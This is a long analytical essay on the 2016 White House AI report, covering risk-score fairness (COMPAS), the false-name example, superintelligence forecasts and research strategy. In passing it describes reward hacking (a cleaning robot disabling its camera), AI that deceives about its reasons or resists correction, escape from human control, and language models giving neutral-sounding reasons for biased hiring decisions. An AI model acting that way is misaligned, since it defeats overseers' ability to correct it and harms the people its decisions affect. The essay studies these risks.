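The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, sent a response dated 22 July, the closing day. The group was optimistic about AI but urged the government to act quickly, because the technology would spread faster than institutions could adapt. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University gave nearly the opposite advice, recommending patience and "permissionless innovation", the principle that developers should generally be free to try new things without asking first.

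The first 95 responses include none from the national civil rights organisations that had met the White House's big data group in 2014. This is only weak evidence that they ignored the request, since organisations seem to have responded late.

### Responses that joined the two concerns

A few respondents treated fairness and control as parts of one problem. Terry Bollinger, responding as an individual, asked for AI systems that provably follow reasonable rules even in very unusual circumstances. He thought current systems were nowhere near able to plot against people, and that the greatest danger was that they could quickly spread human mistakes around the world. One of his examples was a system that learns its trainers' racial biases and applies them when it assesses traffic accidents.

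Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman, who worked on AI at MIT, proposed that nobody should use an autonomous system whose decisions could affect someone's welfare unless it can explain its reasons coherently. People would have to be able to understand the explanation and challenge it in a proceeding like a trial. If the reasons proved inadequate, people would have to be able to change the system so that it could not justify a similar action in the same way again. Winston and Sussman called such a system "corrigible", a word that MIRI also used for machines that accept correction.

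The rule would give a person on a no-fly list the appeal that Ryan Calo had asked about in Seattle, and require the control that the AI risk community wanted. But Winston and Sussman conceded that deep learning produces only numerical weights and no coherent account of its reasons. Until researchers solved that problem, the rule would have kept some of the most effective AI methods of 2016 from making such decisions on their own. The rule also depends on a system's account of its reasons being true, which would be hard to check if the system could deceive people.

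Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan told a story set in 2032, in which a social media company uses an AI system to maximise its profits. The system calculates that profits are 0.6 percent higher when one party holds the presidency, and that supporters of the other party are 1.3 percent more likely to switch if they see 30 percent more posts from friends on the opposite side. It therefore changes what those supporters see in five swing states. The system has no political opinions or ill will, and does exactly what the company built it to do. Toyama thought that everything in the story except the system acting on its own was already possible in 2016, if a company's executives ordered it.

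He asked for much stronger measures than Critch or OpenAI did. He said a person or company should be legally responsible for whatever a system does, riskier systems should need licences, and some systems should record every decision and the reasons for it, like an aircraft's flight recorder. He expected industry to fight the licences "tooth and nail".

Toyama wanted the strictest rules for "active" systems, which do more than provide information. The system in his story only selects which posts people see, so it might count as passive. He recognised that the boundary was unclear and proposed separate laws on manipulation, which he said would require a dramatic rethinking of the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech.

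## How the October report joined fairness and safety in one chapter

Like Winston and Sussman, the National Science and Technology Council treated fairness and control as parts of one problem. Its October report covered both in one chapter, "Fairness, Safety, and Governance", where the Council wrote that their challenges are related "at a technical level". It argued that people who work on either one try to prevent deliberate discrimination or failure, avoid unintended consequences, and produce evidence that gives others "justified confidence" that unintended failures are unlikely.

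The executive summary's shorter version of this claim leaves out deliberate discrimination and is the better guide to the chapter. The council briefly conceded that a developer who wants a biased algorithm can build one, but otherwise wrote about developers who mean well. It wanted to correct the misconception that algorithms always do what their designers choose, and so are biased only if their designers are. In practice, it wrote, developers may not understand their own system well enough to prevent biased results. This argument is true, and it let officials discuss discrimination with technology companies without accusing anyone. It also made discrimination look like a fault that engineers could remove, a view that the council's own examples only partly support.

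### Risk scores in court

The council's first example was ProPublica's investigation of software that predicts reoffending. The council said that some judges and prison officials used such tools, which were apparently biased, and that a lack of data, especially good data, was among the biggest concerns in criminal justice. It did not describe what the reporters had measured or the dispute that followed.

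For ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The tool calculates its scores from 137 questions, none about race. But Tim Brennan, who co-founded its maker, Northpointe, said that leaving out everything that correlates with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the scores less accurate.

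| Error | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 47.7% | 28.0% |

Northpointe replied that the tool was equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica stood by its findings but agreed that about 60 percent of the people COMPAS rated higher risk went on to commit new crimes, whether they were black or white. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because they were measuring different things.

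An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool labels 60 percent of the future reoffenders high risk, and 60 percent of the people it labels high risk do reoffend. In the first group, it labels 500 people high risk, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly. Those 200 are 40 percent of the people in the group who will not reoffend. In the second group, it labels 300 people high risk, 180 correctly and 120 wrongly. Those 120 are only about 17 percent of the people in that group who will not reoffend.

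Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general result of this kind in September, a few weeks before the October report came out. They set three conditions for scores that state a probability:

- Calibration: of the people in either group with a score of, say, 0.6, 60 percent should reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who will not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
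- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires something close to one of those two cases. Better data would not remove the conflict unless it allowed perfect prediction, because Kleinberg and colleagues already assumed that the tool knows the true probability of reoffending for every kind of defendant.

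The council mentioned neither Northpointe's reply nor the proof, both of which weaken its account of bias as an unintended failure. Where the groups' rates differ, a court that uses such scores has to give up one kind of equality, and the people disadvantaged by that choice have a reasonable complaint. Testing can measure the inequality, but the court still has to decide which kind to accept.

The council's concern about data still partly applies, because the rates come from records of arrests and charges. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used methods for separating causes from correlations and found racial bias in the COMPAS data, as well as evidence that models such as COMPAS made that bias worse. It also found that making a model fairer does not always make it less accurate. If the records exaggerate the difference between the groups, correcting them would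 reduce the conflict, but the conflict would disappear only if the true rates were equal.

### Hiring and false names

The council also warned, as White House officials did again in December, that hiring software can repeat the bias in an employer's past decisions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a notorious example from 2018, in which a hiring tool became biased against women by learning from historical data.

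The council used an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to show that bias can arise even when the data contains no prejudiced decisions. Some websites require real names and use software to find and cancel accounts with false ones. The software may learn that a first name nobody else has is probably false, because people who invent names often choose fanciful ones. The rule works for most users but fails for an ethnic minority whose real first names are often unique on the site.

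The council gave no figures, so the ones below are illustrative.

| Accounts | Number | With a unique first name | Mistakes under the rule "unique means false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, majority | 9,500 | 95 (1%) | 95 wrongly flagged |
| Genuine, minority | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60 wrongly flagged |
| False | 400 | 320 (80%) | 80 missed |
| Total | 10,000 | 475 | 235 |

The rule is right about 9,765 of the 10,000 accounts, or 97.65 percent. But it wrongly flags 60 percent of the minority and only 1 percent of the majority. Minority users would be better off if the site tossed a coin. The site's engineers have little reason to notice, because correcting every mistake about the minority would raise overall accuracy only to 98.25 percent. They could gain more by catching the 80 false accounts that the rule misses.

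The council wrote that the problem would arise simply because the minority is less numerous. Hardt (2014), in *How big data is unfair*, also stressed that names in some ethnic groups are far more diverse, which affects the remedy. Suppose each member of a minority has one of 200 equally common first names that nobody outside the group uses. Among 100 members, the chance that a given person's name is unique is (199/200)⁹⁹, or about 61 percent. Among 1,000 members, it is (199/200)⁹⁹⁹, or less than 1 percent. Small numbers are therefore enough to cause the problem, as the council said, and a larger sample would solve it. But if the group has 2,000 equally common names, the chance among 1,000 members is still about 61 percent, and the site would need a far larger sample.

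The site could instead learn a separate rule for each group. Hardt pointed out that the site would then have to find out users' ethnicity and act on it, which many people would find objectionable in itself. It is also often unclear who belongs to which group, and finding a good combination of rules can take much more computation. The council explained how the bias arises but left out these difficulties in removing it.

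### Testing and explanation

The council's advice on testing shows the link between fairness and safety most clearly. Andrew Moore had argued at the Pittsburgh safety workshop for long lists of specialised tests. The council put his argument in the fairness half of the chapter, together with the example of photo captions that labelled dark-skinned people as gorillas. The captioning model had no concept of race or of the history that made the label so offensive, so people had to look for such errors. Testing each group separately would also expose the false-name rule at once, if someone thought to test the group it affected.

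The council listed several ways to examine a system. Investigators can watch how it behaves in real use, as ProPublica did. They can also use black-box testing, as in Anupam Datta's method, giving the system invented cases without seeing how it works inside. A developer can publish the design so that others can copy and analyse it, or publish only enough for the public to judge the risk of bias.

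Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so an outsider would have needed its cooperation for most of this. The council accepted that companies might withhold some information as proprietary, but did not say who should decide how much they must reveal. Three weeks earlier, the *AI Now Report* had called for legal protection for outside auditors, but none of the council's 23 recommendations includes it.

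The council also hoped for models whose decisions people can understand, because someone who knows the reasons for a decision can question the assumptions behind it. Knowing the reasons would help Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man whose COMPAS score came up at his sentencing, only if the court also let him challenge the score. ProPublica reported that defendants rarely had an opportunity to do so.

### The safety half

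Most of the chapter's safety half draws on the Pittsburgh workshop. The council described the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", quoted the list of five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and called for AI to become a mature engineering field. It summed up the five problems as how to give machines common sense. That summary fits the example of a cleaning robot putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet, but it fits reward hacking less well, because a robot rewarded for seeing no mess would still get its full reward by disabling its camera, even if it understood the office perfectly.

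The council set a stricter standard for safety than for fairness. It wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners cannot be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. The fairness half of the chapter sets no such condition for a system that may be discriminating. A faulty car or aircraft can kill people, while a judge can disregard a faulty score, which may justify the difference. But judges do not always disregard faulty scores, and a defendant may spend months in prison as a result.

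### Recommendations 16 to 19

| Recommendation | Addressed to | What the council wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Federal agencies that use AI in important decisions about individuals | Extra care that the systems work and are fair, based on verification and validation |
| 17 | Federal agencies that give grants to state and local governments for such systems | A review of grant terms, so that the systems are sufficiently transparent and there is evidence that they work and are fair |
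| 18 | Schools and universities | Ethics, security, privacy and safety in AI and computing courses |
| 19 | AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies | Cooperation towards a mature field of AI safety engineering |

The two recommendations on fairness are addressed to agencies that report to the president and concern decisions the government was already making. The Justice Department's National Institute of Corrections encouraged the use of risk assessments at every stage of criminal justice, according to ProPublica, and a bill in Congress would have required them in federal prisons. In 2014 Eric Holder, then attorney general, had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study whether risk scores introduced bias, but it did not start a study.

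Recommendation 17 could apply to states and counties that buy such tools, but only where federal grants pay for them. The council did not define "sufficiently transparent". Recommendation 16 applies safety engineering methods to fairness, which is the most practical result of combining the two subjects. But a risk score can only be verified against a specification, so an agency buying a score would first have to decide which of Kleinberg's conditions the score should meet, and the council gave no guidance on that.

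Recommendation 19 includes no action for the government. Researchers and their societies can write standards and share methods, but they can't stop a company from selling a system that doesn't meet those standards. Elsewhere in the report, the council asked the Department of Transportation to keep developing rules for cars and drones, but it relied on the profession for AI safety in general.

The council did not recommend in the chapter that private employers, lenders or landlords make their systems fair, although hiring was one of the chapter's main examples. It also did not ask the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or the Federal Trade Commission to investigate them.

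### What fairness and safety have in common

The council was right that fairness and safety share technical problems, including the gap between a goal and its measurement. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but the records show whom the police arrested. Reward hacking, as when the cleaning robot disables its camera, depends on the same kind of gap.

Fairness and safety also share the problem of distributional shift, in which a system meets data that differ from its training data. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) examines how different kinds of shift relate to fairness, security and trustworthiness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared research from the two fields and found work in both on shifting data, badly specified requirements, misleading benchmarks and systems that nobody can explain. But the false-name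 rule fails even without distributional shift, when the users it judges are exactly like those in its training data, because it applies a pattern to the minority that holds only for the majority.

An experiment on hiring provides the best recent support for the council's claim. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models pairs of job applications that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the applicant's name, and instructed the models not to discriminate. In simple tests the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, always in favour of black and female candidates. The models' written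 reasoning gave neutral-sounding explanations for the biased decisions.

This is what the council meant by the move from a closed to an open world. The remedy came from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Karvonen and Marks recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for texts about two groups. They averaged the activations for each group and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that represents race or gender. When the model processed a new application, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The bias usually fell below 1 percent and never exceeded 2.5 percent. The method worked on real CVs even though they had found the directions using artificial examples.

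### What the claim leaves out

Even so, a safer system is not necessarily fairer. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, points out that developers usually train for good average results, whereas fairness depends on how results are distributed. A system can improve on average while the gap between groups widens. With the false-name rule, for example, an average of 97.65 percent reveals little about 1 percent of the users.

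Measures meant to make a system safer can also make it less fair, a conflict the council did not consider. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) lists several papers which found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, harmed racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English.

Zilly's case shows a different gap, because the harm came from how the court used the COMPAS software. He had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. After seeing his COMPAS scores, the judge rejected the agreement and sentenced him to two years in state prison. Brennan testified on appeal that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then reduced the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score. The software need not have malfunctioned for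 this to happen.

Safety engineers have a method for this, called a safety case. It covers only a particular use, so evidence about planning a prisoner's treatment would not justify using the score for sentencing. But someone must have the authority to demand a safety case and to refuse the use if it fails. Fairness and safety both require this, since a car maker and a court each need someone other than the seller to decide what risk is acceptable. The council related fairness and safety only "at a technical level", which left out this shared need.

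Some of the most important decisions come before any engineering. The council explained how a website might wrongly cancel the accounts of people with unusual names, but did not ask whether the website should require real names. Similarly, a county can test several risk scores without asking whether judges should use one, and defendants have little say.

### How far the two fields have worked together

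The two fields were still taking shape when the council wrote its report. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces their formal development to the mid-2010s. If they shared as much as the council believed, we might have expected their researchers to work together more over the next decade than they did.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They classified the papers by keywords, and only 9.5 percent used keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-author links stayed within one field. A safety researcher could reach 16.9 percent of ethics researchers within five co-author links, compared with 21.5 percent if the safety and ethics labels had been assigned at random.

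The two fields are divided, but Roytburg and Miller overstated how much the links between them depend on a few people. They found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields, and called collaboration between them extremely fragile. The figure was 52.9 percent when field labels were assigned at random, so most of that concentration comes from the network as a whole. Half of the authors with at least two papers also had keywords from both fields in their work, though a single keyword from the other field was enough to count.

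The two fields are similarly separate in their citations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research, including work that laboratories had published themselves. They found that 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. A language model rated how seriously each paper engaged with the other field, and the researchers checked a sample of the ratings. Only 163 papers engaged with the other field in any depth or combined its ideas with their own, and 59 of those did both.

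Those 59 papers fit poorly with the council's account of where the two subjects meet. About 31 percent of them dealt with moral reasoning and 25 percent with how systems learn what people want, compared with about 10 percent each among papers that ignored the other field. None dealt with robustness against errors and attacks, compared with about 20 percent of the papers that ignored the other field. Researchers in both fields work on technical problems that the council would have recognised as related, but mostly separately. When they address each other, they tend to discuss whose values a system should follow, which the council left out.

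Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 based on their titles and abstracts. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent and overtook the share on ethics.

| Share of papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyse the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
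| Use evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

ProPublica's investigation would belong with the ethics papers because it was an audit of a system in use. Karvonen and Marks, unusually, used a method typical of safety research to study a fairness problem.

Part of the contrast comes from how Silva and Oduro defined their terms. They counted work as safety only if it dealt with highly capable systems and the catastrophic risks they might pose, and they generally classified research on social bias as ethics. They acknowledged this and added a check that did not depend on the classification, which found that only 3 of 254 papers mainly about race described racial harm in the language of safety. But they also put work on the robustness and explanation of ordinary systems in a separate category from both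 safety and ethics. In 2016 the council had called much of that work safety, and it was the area where fairness and safety had seemed closest.

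## What the White House said about superintelligence and long-term research

The National Science and Technology Council discussed General AI and superintelligence in an introductory survey of the state of AI, more than twenty pages before its chapter on fairness and safety. The safety chapter leaves both topics out. It describes a cleaning robot that disables its own camera, an example Dario Amodei presented in Pittsburgh, so readers don't learn there that Amodei saw Bostrom's scenarios as the same kind of fault in a far more capable system.

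### The council's judgements

The council saw a "broad chasm" between existing systems and General AI, which decades of research had hardly narrowed. It shared the consensus among private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. In the covering letter, Holdren and Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

A footnote shows less agreement than this suggests. It gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries from now. The council used the rest of the footnote to warn against optimism. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) (the "research plan"), released with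 the October report, was more careful. It said there was "no general consensus", although most AI researchers believed that General AI was still decades away.

The council described the intelligence explosion fairly, including the fear that it might leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It associated this scenario with science fiction and recent statements by influential industry leaders, and did not mention Bostrom's book or any other academic argument for it. It added in a footnote that explosive growth might not be possible, and that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after it surpassed human intelligence. Gradual growth would give people more time to correct mistakes, but they would still have to work out how to control machines more capable than themselves.

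The council concluded from this that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". The same paragraph ended with a weaker claim, that these concerns deserved some attention but should not be the "main driver" of AI policy. Hardly anyone in the AI risk community had asked for them to be the main driver. The stronger claim is controversial, and it depends partly on how soon superintelligence might arrive.

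### The survey behind the dates

The council cited one survey of experts, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how it would affect humanity in the long run.

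| Group | Replies | Median year for a 10% chance | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Of which extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
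| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The council reported that half of the respondents expected at least an even chance by 2040, and called such predictions highly uncertain. Its caution was justified, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts and that the largest group came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees were also the most likely to reply. In the other three groups, the median date for an even chance was 2048 or 2050. Oren Etzioni, who doubted the results, sent his own survey to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2016, but his answer choices differed so much that the two surveys are hard to compare.

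Even so, the most cited authors did not think such machines were very unlikely within 20 years. A straight line between their two median dates gives a chance of about 28 percent by 2036, or about 41 percent for all respondents. The council's General AI has to match people at every cognitive task, so its chance should be lower, but the survey does not support treating it as negligible.

The council also left out the respondents' views on harm. On average, they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad long-run effect at 31 percent, where "extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe. Larger surveys later produced lower figures. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) both reported a median estimate of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome, which included human extinction.

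### The argument that the policies are the same

The council did not rely on dates alone. It wrote that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. If so, officials would not have to settle the dispute about superintelligence at all, which must have appealed to a subcommittee representing 27 departments, agencies and White House offices. The council gave the argument only a few sentences. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

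1. General AI is decades away, so the government can wait before it takes measures aimed only at superintelligence.
2. The best preparation for later risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks of existing systems.
3. Research on more capable systems, and on how to manage them, is worth funding in any case.
4. No other measure would be worth its cost now if the fears are justified but a waste if they are not.

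The council stated or implied the first three. It never stated the fourth, but without it the conclusion does not follow.

Whether the government can wait depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when General AI arrives. Andrew Critch of MIRI had told OSTP that a new field of research develops slowly. Researchers told the council that major advances in computer science had also been slow, taking 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. The research plan gives a figure of more than 30 years for the World Wide Web and deep learning. If research on controlling advanced AI took equally long, work that began in 2016 would mature between 2031 and 2046, or later, so there might be no time to spare even if General AI were decades away.

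Dealing with present risks is good preparation for later ones that resemble them. Reward hacking is one example, and computer security is another, because a powerful system that outsiders can break into is dangerous whatever its goals are. Privacy rules would do much less to control a superintelligence, and working on existing systems gives researchers little practice with a system that resists correction.

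The premise about research is the most convincing, but it obscures a disagreement about which research to fund and how much. The council wanted faster progress in AI generally, and the research plan includes General AI among the subjects that need sustained federal investment. Someone who thought the fears were unjustified would have no reason to object, but someone who shared them might want research on control to get well ahead first.

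### A worked case

Simple arithmetic shows what the unstated premise requires. Suppose an extra precaution costs c. Let p be the chance that the danger arises within the planning period, L the loss if it does, and r the share of that loss that the precaution would avoid. The precaution is worthwhile when

p × r × L > c.

The figures below are invented for illustration. The loss L is $10 trillion and the precaution costs $1 billion.

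| Chance of the danger (p) | Share of loss avoided (r) | Expected saving (p × r × L) | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $5 billion | Yes |
| 0.5% | 1% | $500 million | No |
| 0.01% | 1% | $10 million | No |
| 5% | 0.01% | $50 million | No |

Two officials might agree that a precaution would avoid 1 percent of the loss, but one puts the danger at 5 percent and would pay up to $5 billion, while the other puts it at 0.01 percent and would pay up to $10 million. They should disagree about every such precaution that costs between $10 million and $5 billion. The council's argument holds only if hardly any real measures fall in that range.

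That could be true if even people who take the danger seriously thought p was very small, but this is hard to maintain given the survey the council cited. Multiplying the most cited authors' 28 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2036 by their 8 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome gives about 2 percent. This estimate is crude because it mixes medians with averages and assumes that early machines would be as dangerous as late ones. But with p at 2 percent, the $1 billion precaution is worthwhile if it avoids just over 0.5 percent of the loss.

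The gap also closes if r is very small, meaning that nothing the government could do in 2016 would have made much difference. If r were one in a million, even the worried official would pay only $500,000.

The formula does not justify every precaution. A measure that delayed useful AI by several years might cost $500 billion in lost benefits, far more than the $5 billion it would be expected to save in the first row. Both carelessness and delay look very expensive if the stakes are as large as the mathematician I. J. Good suggested. In a comment that MIRI excerpted, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price recalled how Good made an early attempt to value an "ultraintelligent" machine. Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the British economy, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign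 is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead.

The council's argument works well for measures that also pay for themselves by reducing ordinary risks. For example, if better tests for reward hacking prevent enough accidents with existing systems to cover the cost of the tests, the government should fund them whatever it thinks of superintelligence.

### Measures that would have differed

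Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, responded within weeks of the October report. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected that the council had compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing, when it should have compared it to the evolution of the human brain. He thought this mistake had led to weak recommendations. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems, and the government to detect and analyse powerful systems around the world as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The expense would be reasonable for systems that might escape human control, though not for software comparable to a phone app.

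Competition is another example. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had recommended that governments give AI developers incentives to work together across companies and countries instead of racing each other. A government that saw AI only as a source of growth and military strength would want to win the race. The council called AI strategically important and wanted to watch other countries' progress, but it also favoured international collaboration on research. It did not discuss how to prevent a race.

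In its research plan, the council wanted federal agencies to support open-source AI tools and contribute their own software, so that any developer with an internet connection could use the latest methods. This policy is sensible if the main danger is that a few companies will dominate the field, but harder to defend if misuse of the latest methods could one day be catastrophic.

Later proposals went further. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues asked OSTP for regulation specific to the most capable models and for regulators to have more insight into how those models are developed. They based these requests partly on harms that existing models already caused, so some of the requests would be justified even without any fear of superintelligence.

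MIRI later used a version of the council's argument that both sides should want the same policies. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* told the government that its proposals, which included restricting the spread of dangerous AI and coordinating with China, would improve policy "regardless of one's assessment of extinction risk". By then, two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), had written in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that they expected AI to soon substantially outperform human experts in every cognitive field, and that they thought catastrophe was highly likely if nothing changed. The council had used the argument to justify changing little, while MIRI used it to justify changing a great deal, so the argument can't settle which policies both sides should want.

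### The best defence of the argument in 2016

The council could have defended its position by arguing that r was close to zero for most regulation. Nobody knew how to build General AI, so nobody could say which systems a rule should cover or what it should require. A rule based on the systems of 2016 might have missed the dangerous ones. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had told OSTP that even carefully designed, adaptable rules might not keep up with changes in AI. Engine, which represents technology start-ups, argued that many systems improve through use, so restricting their use could slow safety work.

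Regulation might even have made things worse. Critch had warned that public fear would make researchers defensive, and the government could have caused such fear by announcing emergency measures against a machine that did not exist. Soares also advised against broad regulation, because experts were very uncertain about the future and AI could do a lot of good in the meantime. His organisation agreed with the council about regulation, although it was the one most worried about superintelligence and the council gave the subject little weight.

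This reasoning supports the decision not to regulate, but it doesn't justify neglecting research and monitoring, which are cheap by comparison and take years to become useful. The council accepted this, since it wanted research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed" and made four recommendations on monitoring and research.

### Milestones

The council thought that society would benefit from better forecasts of AI, but was not optimistic about getting them. It cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. Another review, of 95 predictions about General AI made between 1950 and 2012, found that most forecasters expected it within 20 years, whenever they were writing. These findings are an equally good reason to distrust predictions that General AI will arrive soon and the covering letter's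 claim that it is very unlikely in the next 20 years.

The council suggested forecasting AI progress by surveying experts repeatedly to see how their views changed, running prediction markets in which people earn money for accurate forecasts, and analysing trends in publications and patents. It was most interested in milestones that might show General AI was getting closer. At the workshops and other meetings, officials had asked researchers how the government could recognise these milestones, and the answers fell into three groups.

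Some researchers expected narrow systems to become gradually broader, until one system could handle many loosely defined tasks. A milestone would be a robot that does the full range of routine housework as well as a person. Others expected the separate methods of AI to be unified, and for them a milestone would be a single method that solves problems which previously required several. A third group thought progress depended on solving particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

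The council deserves credit for asking the question and for giving examples that people could check. But the examples are not good warning signs of an intelligence explosion, which would begin when AI systems became good at designing AI systems. None of the examples concerns that skill, and a program could excel at it without being able to clean a kitchen.

In Recommendation 10, the council asked its subcommittee to monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones, and update its list of milestones as expert opinion changed. It also asked the subcommittee to consider reporting to the public. The council recommended that the government monitor AI in other countries (Recommendation 11) and that industry keep the government informed about its progress, including any milestones it might reach soon (Recommendation 12).

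The council did not say what the government should do when someone reached a milestone, and it gave no agency the power to demand information. Commercial laboratories regularly published their results in 2016, but the council recognised that competition might make them more secretive. Under Recommendation 12, the government would have depended on companies to volunteer news of an approaching breakthrough just when they had the most to gain from keeping it secret.

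### Obama's interview with Wired

Obama also trusted in early warning. According to MIT News, he guest-edited the November 2016 issue of Wired and chose to discuss AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, in a conversation the magazine put online on 12 October, the day the October report came out. They had talked in the White House in August, according to Futurism's *Obama*, so the president had formed his views well before the council published its own.

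Obama said that General AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He mentioned conversations with people like Elon Musk and saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show General AI was approaching. If it arrived in 30 or 50 years, or whenever the latest estimates put it, he expected the next generations to "see it coming and figure it out". In a passage quoted by Robohub, he added that most people were worried about losing their jobs to a machine, not about the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion. Crosbie, writing for Inverse, found it both reassuring and a little worrying that a president had thought about a robot takeover.

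Obama took the possibility more seriously than many of the speakers in Pittsburgh had. His reasoning is weak in assuming that people who see General AI coming will figure it out in time. Benchmarks help only if the research is already under way. If the first clear benchmark came five years before General AI and the necessary research took 15 years from then, his grandchildren would see the problem coming but finish the research ten years late.

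### Recommendation 13 and the research plan

Recommendation 13 was to give priority to "basic and long-term AI research". "Long-term" here describes research on any subject that takes many years to produce results, and the "high-risk" projects that the council also wanted are ones that may well fail. The recommendation does not mention safety or superintelligence. The council's reason was economic: companies do too little basic research because each bears the full cost of its own work while everyone benefits. According to studies that the council cited, total spending on research and development was between a quarter and half of the level that would be best for economic growth.

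The research plan is more specific. A task force of officials wrote it, led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of IARPA, who had spoken in Pittsburgh about advanced AI. Two of its seven strategies cover the concerns of the AI ethics and AI risk communities.

| | Strategy 3: ethical, legal and societal implications | Strategy 4: safety and security |
|---|---|---|
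| Problems | Biased or misused data; decisions that people cannot examine; vague principles and conflicting values | Conditions that nobody tested; behaviour learned after release; goals that do not match what programmers intended; unpredictable human responses |
| Research wanted | Fairness, transparency and accountability by design; algorithms that follow laws and social norms; architectures for ethical reasoning | Explanations; trust; verification and validation; defence against attacks; long-term safety and value alignment |

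Strategy 3 has one paragraph on the AI ethics community's main concern, that automated decisions may harm people because of their race, gender, age or income. Most of the rest is about machines that reason ethically. Parker, Matheny and their colleagues suggested training systems on moral dilemmas labelled with the preferred answer, or adding a second program that judges whether each action of the first is legal and ethical. A machine that solves moral dilemmas correctly would not help a tenant find out why a landlord's software rejected her. After the New York symposium, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker had proposed quite different measures, such as ways for people to contest automated decisions and legal protection for outside auditors.

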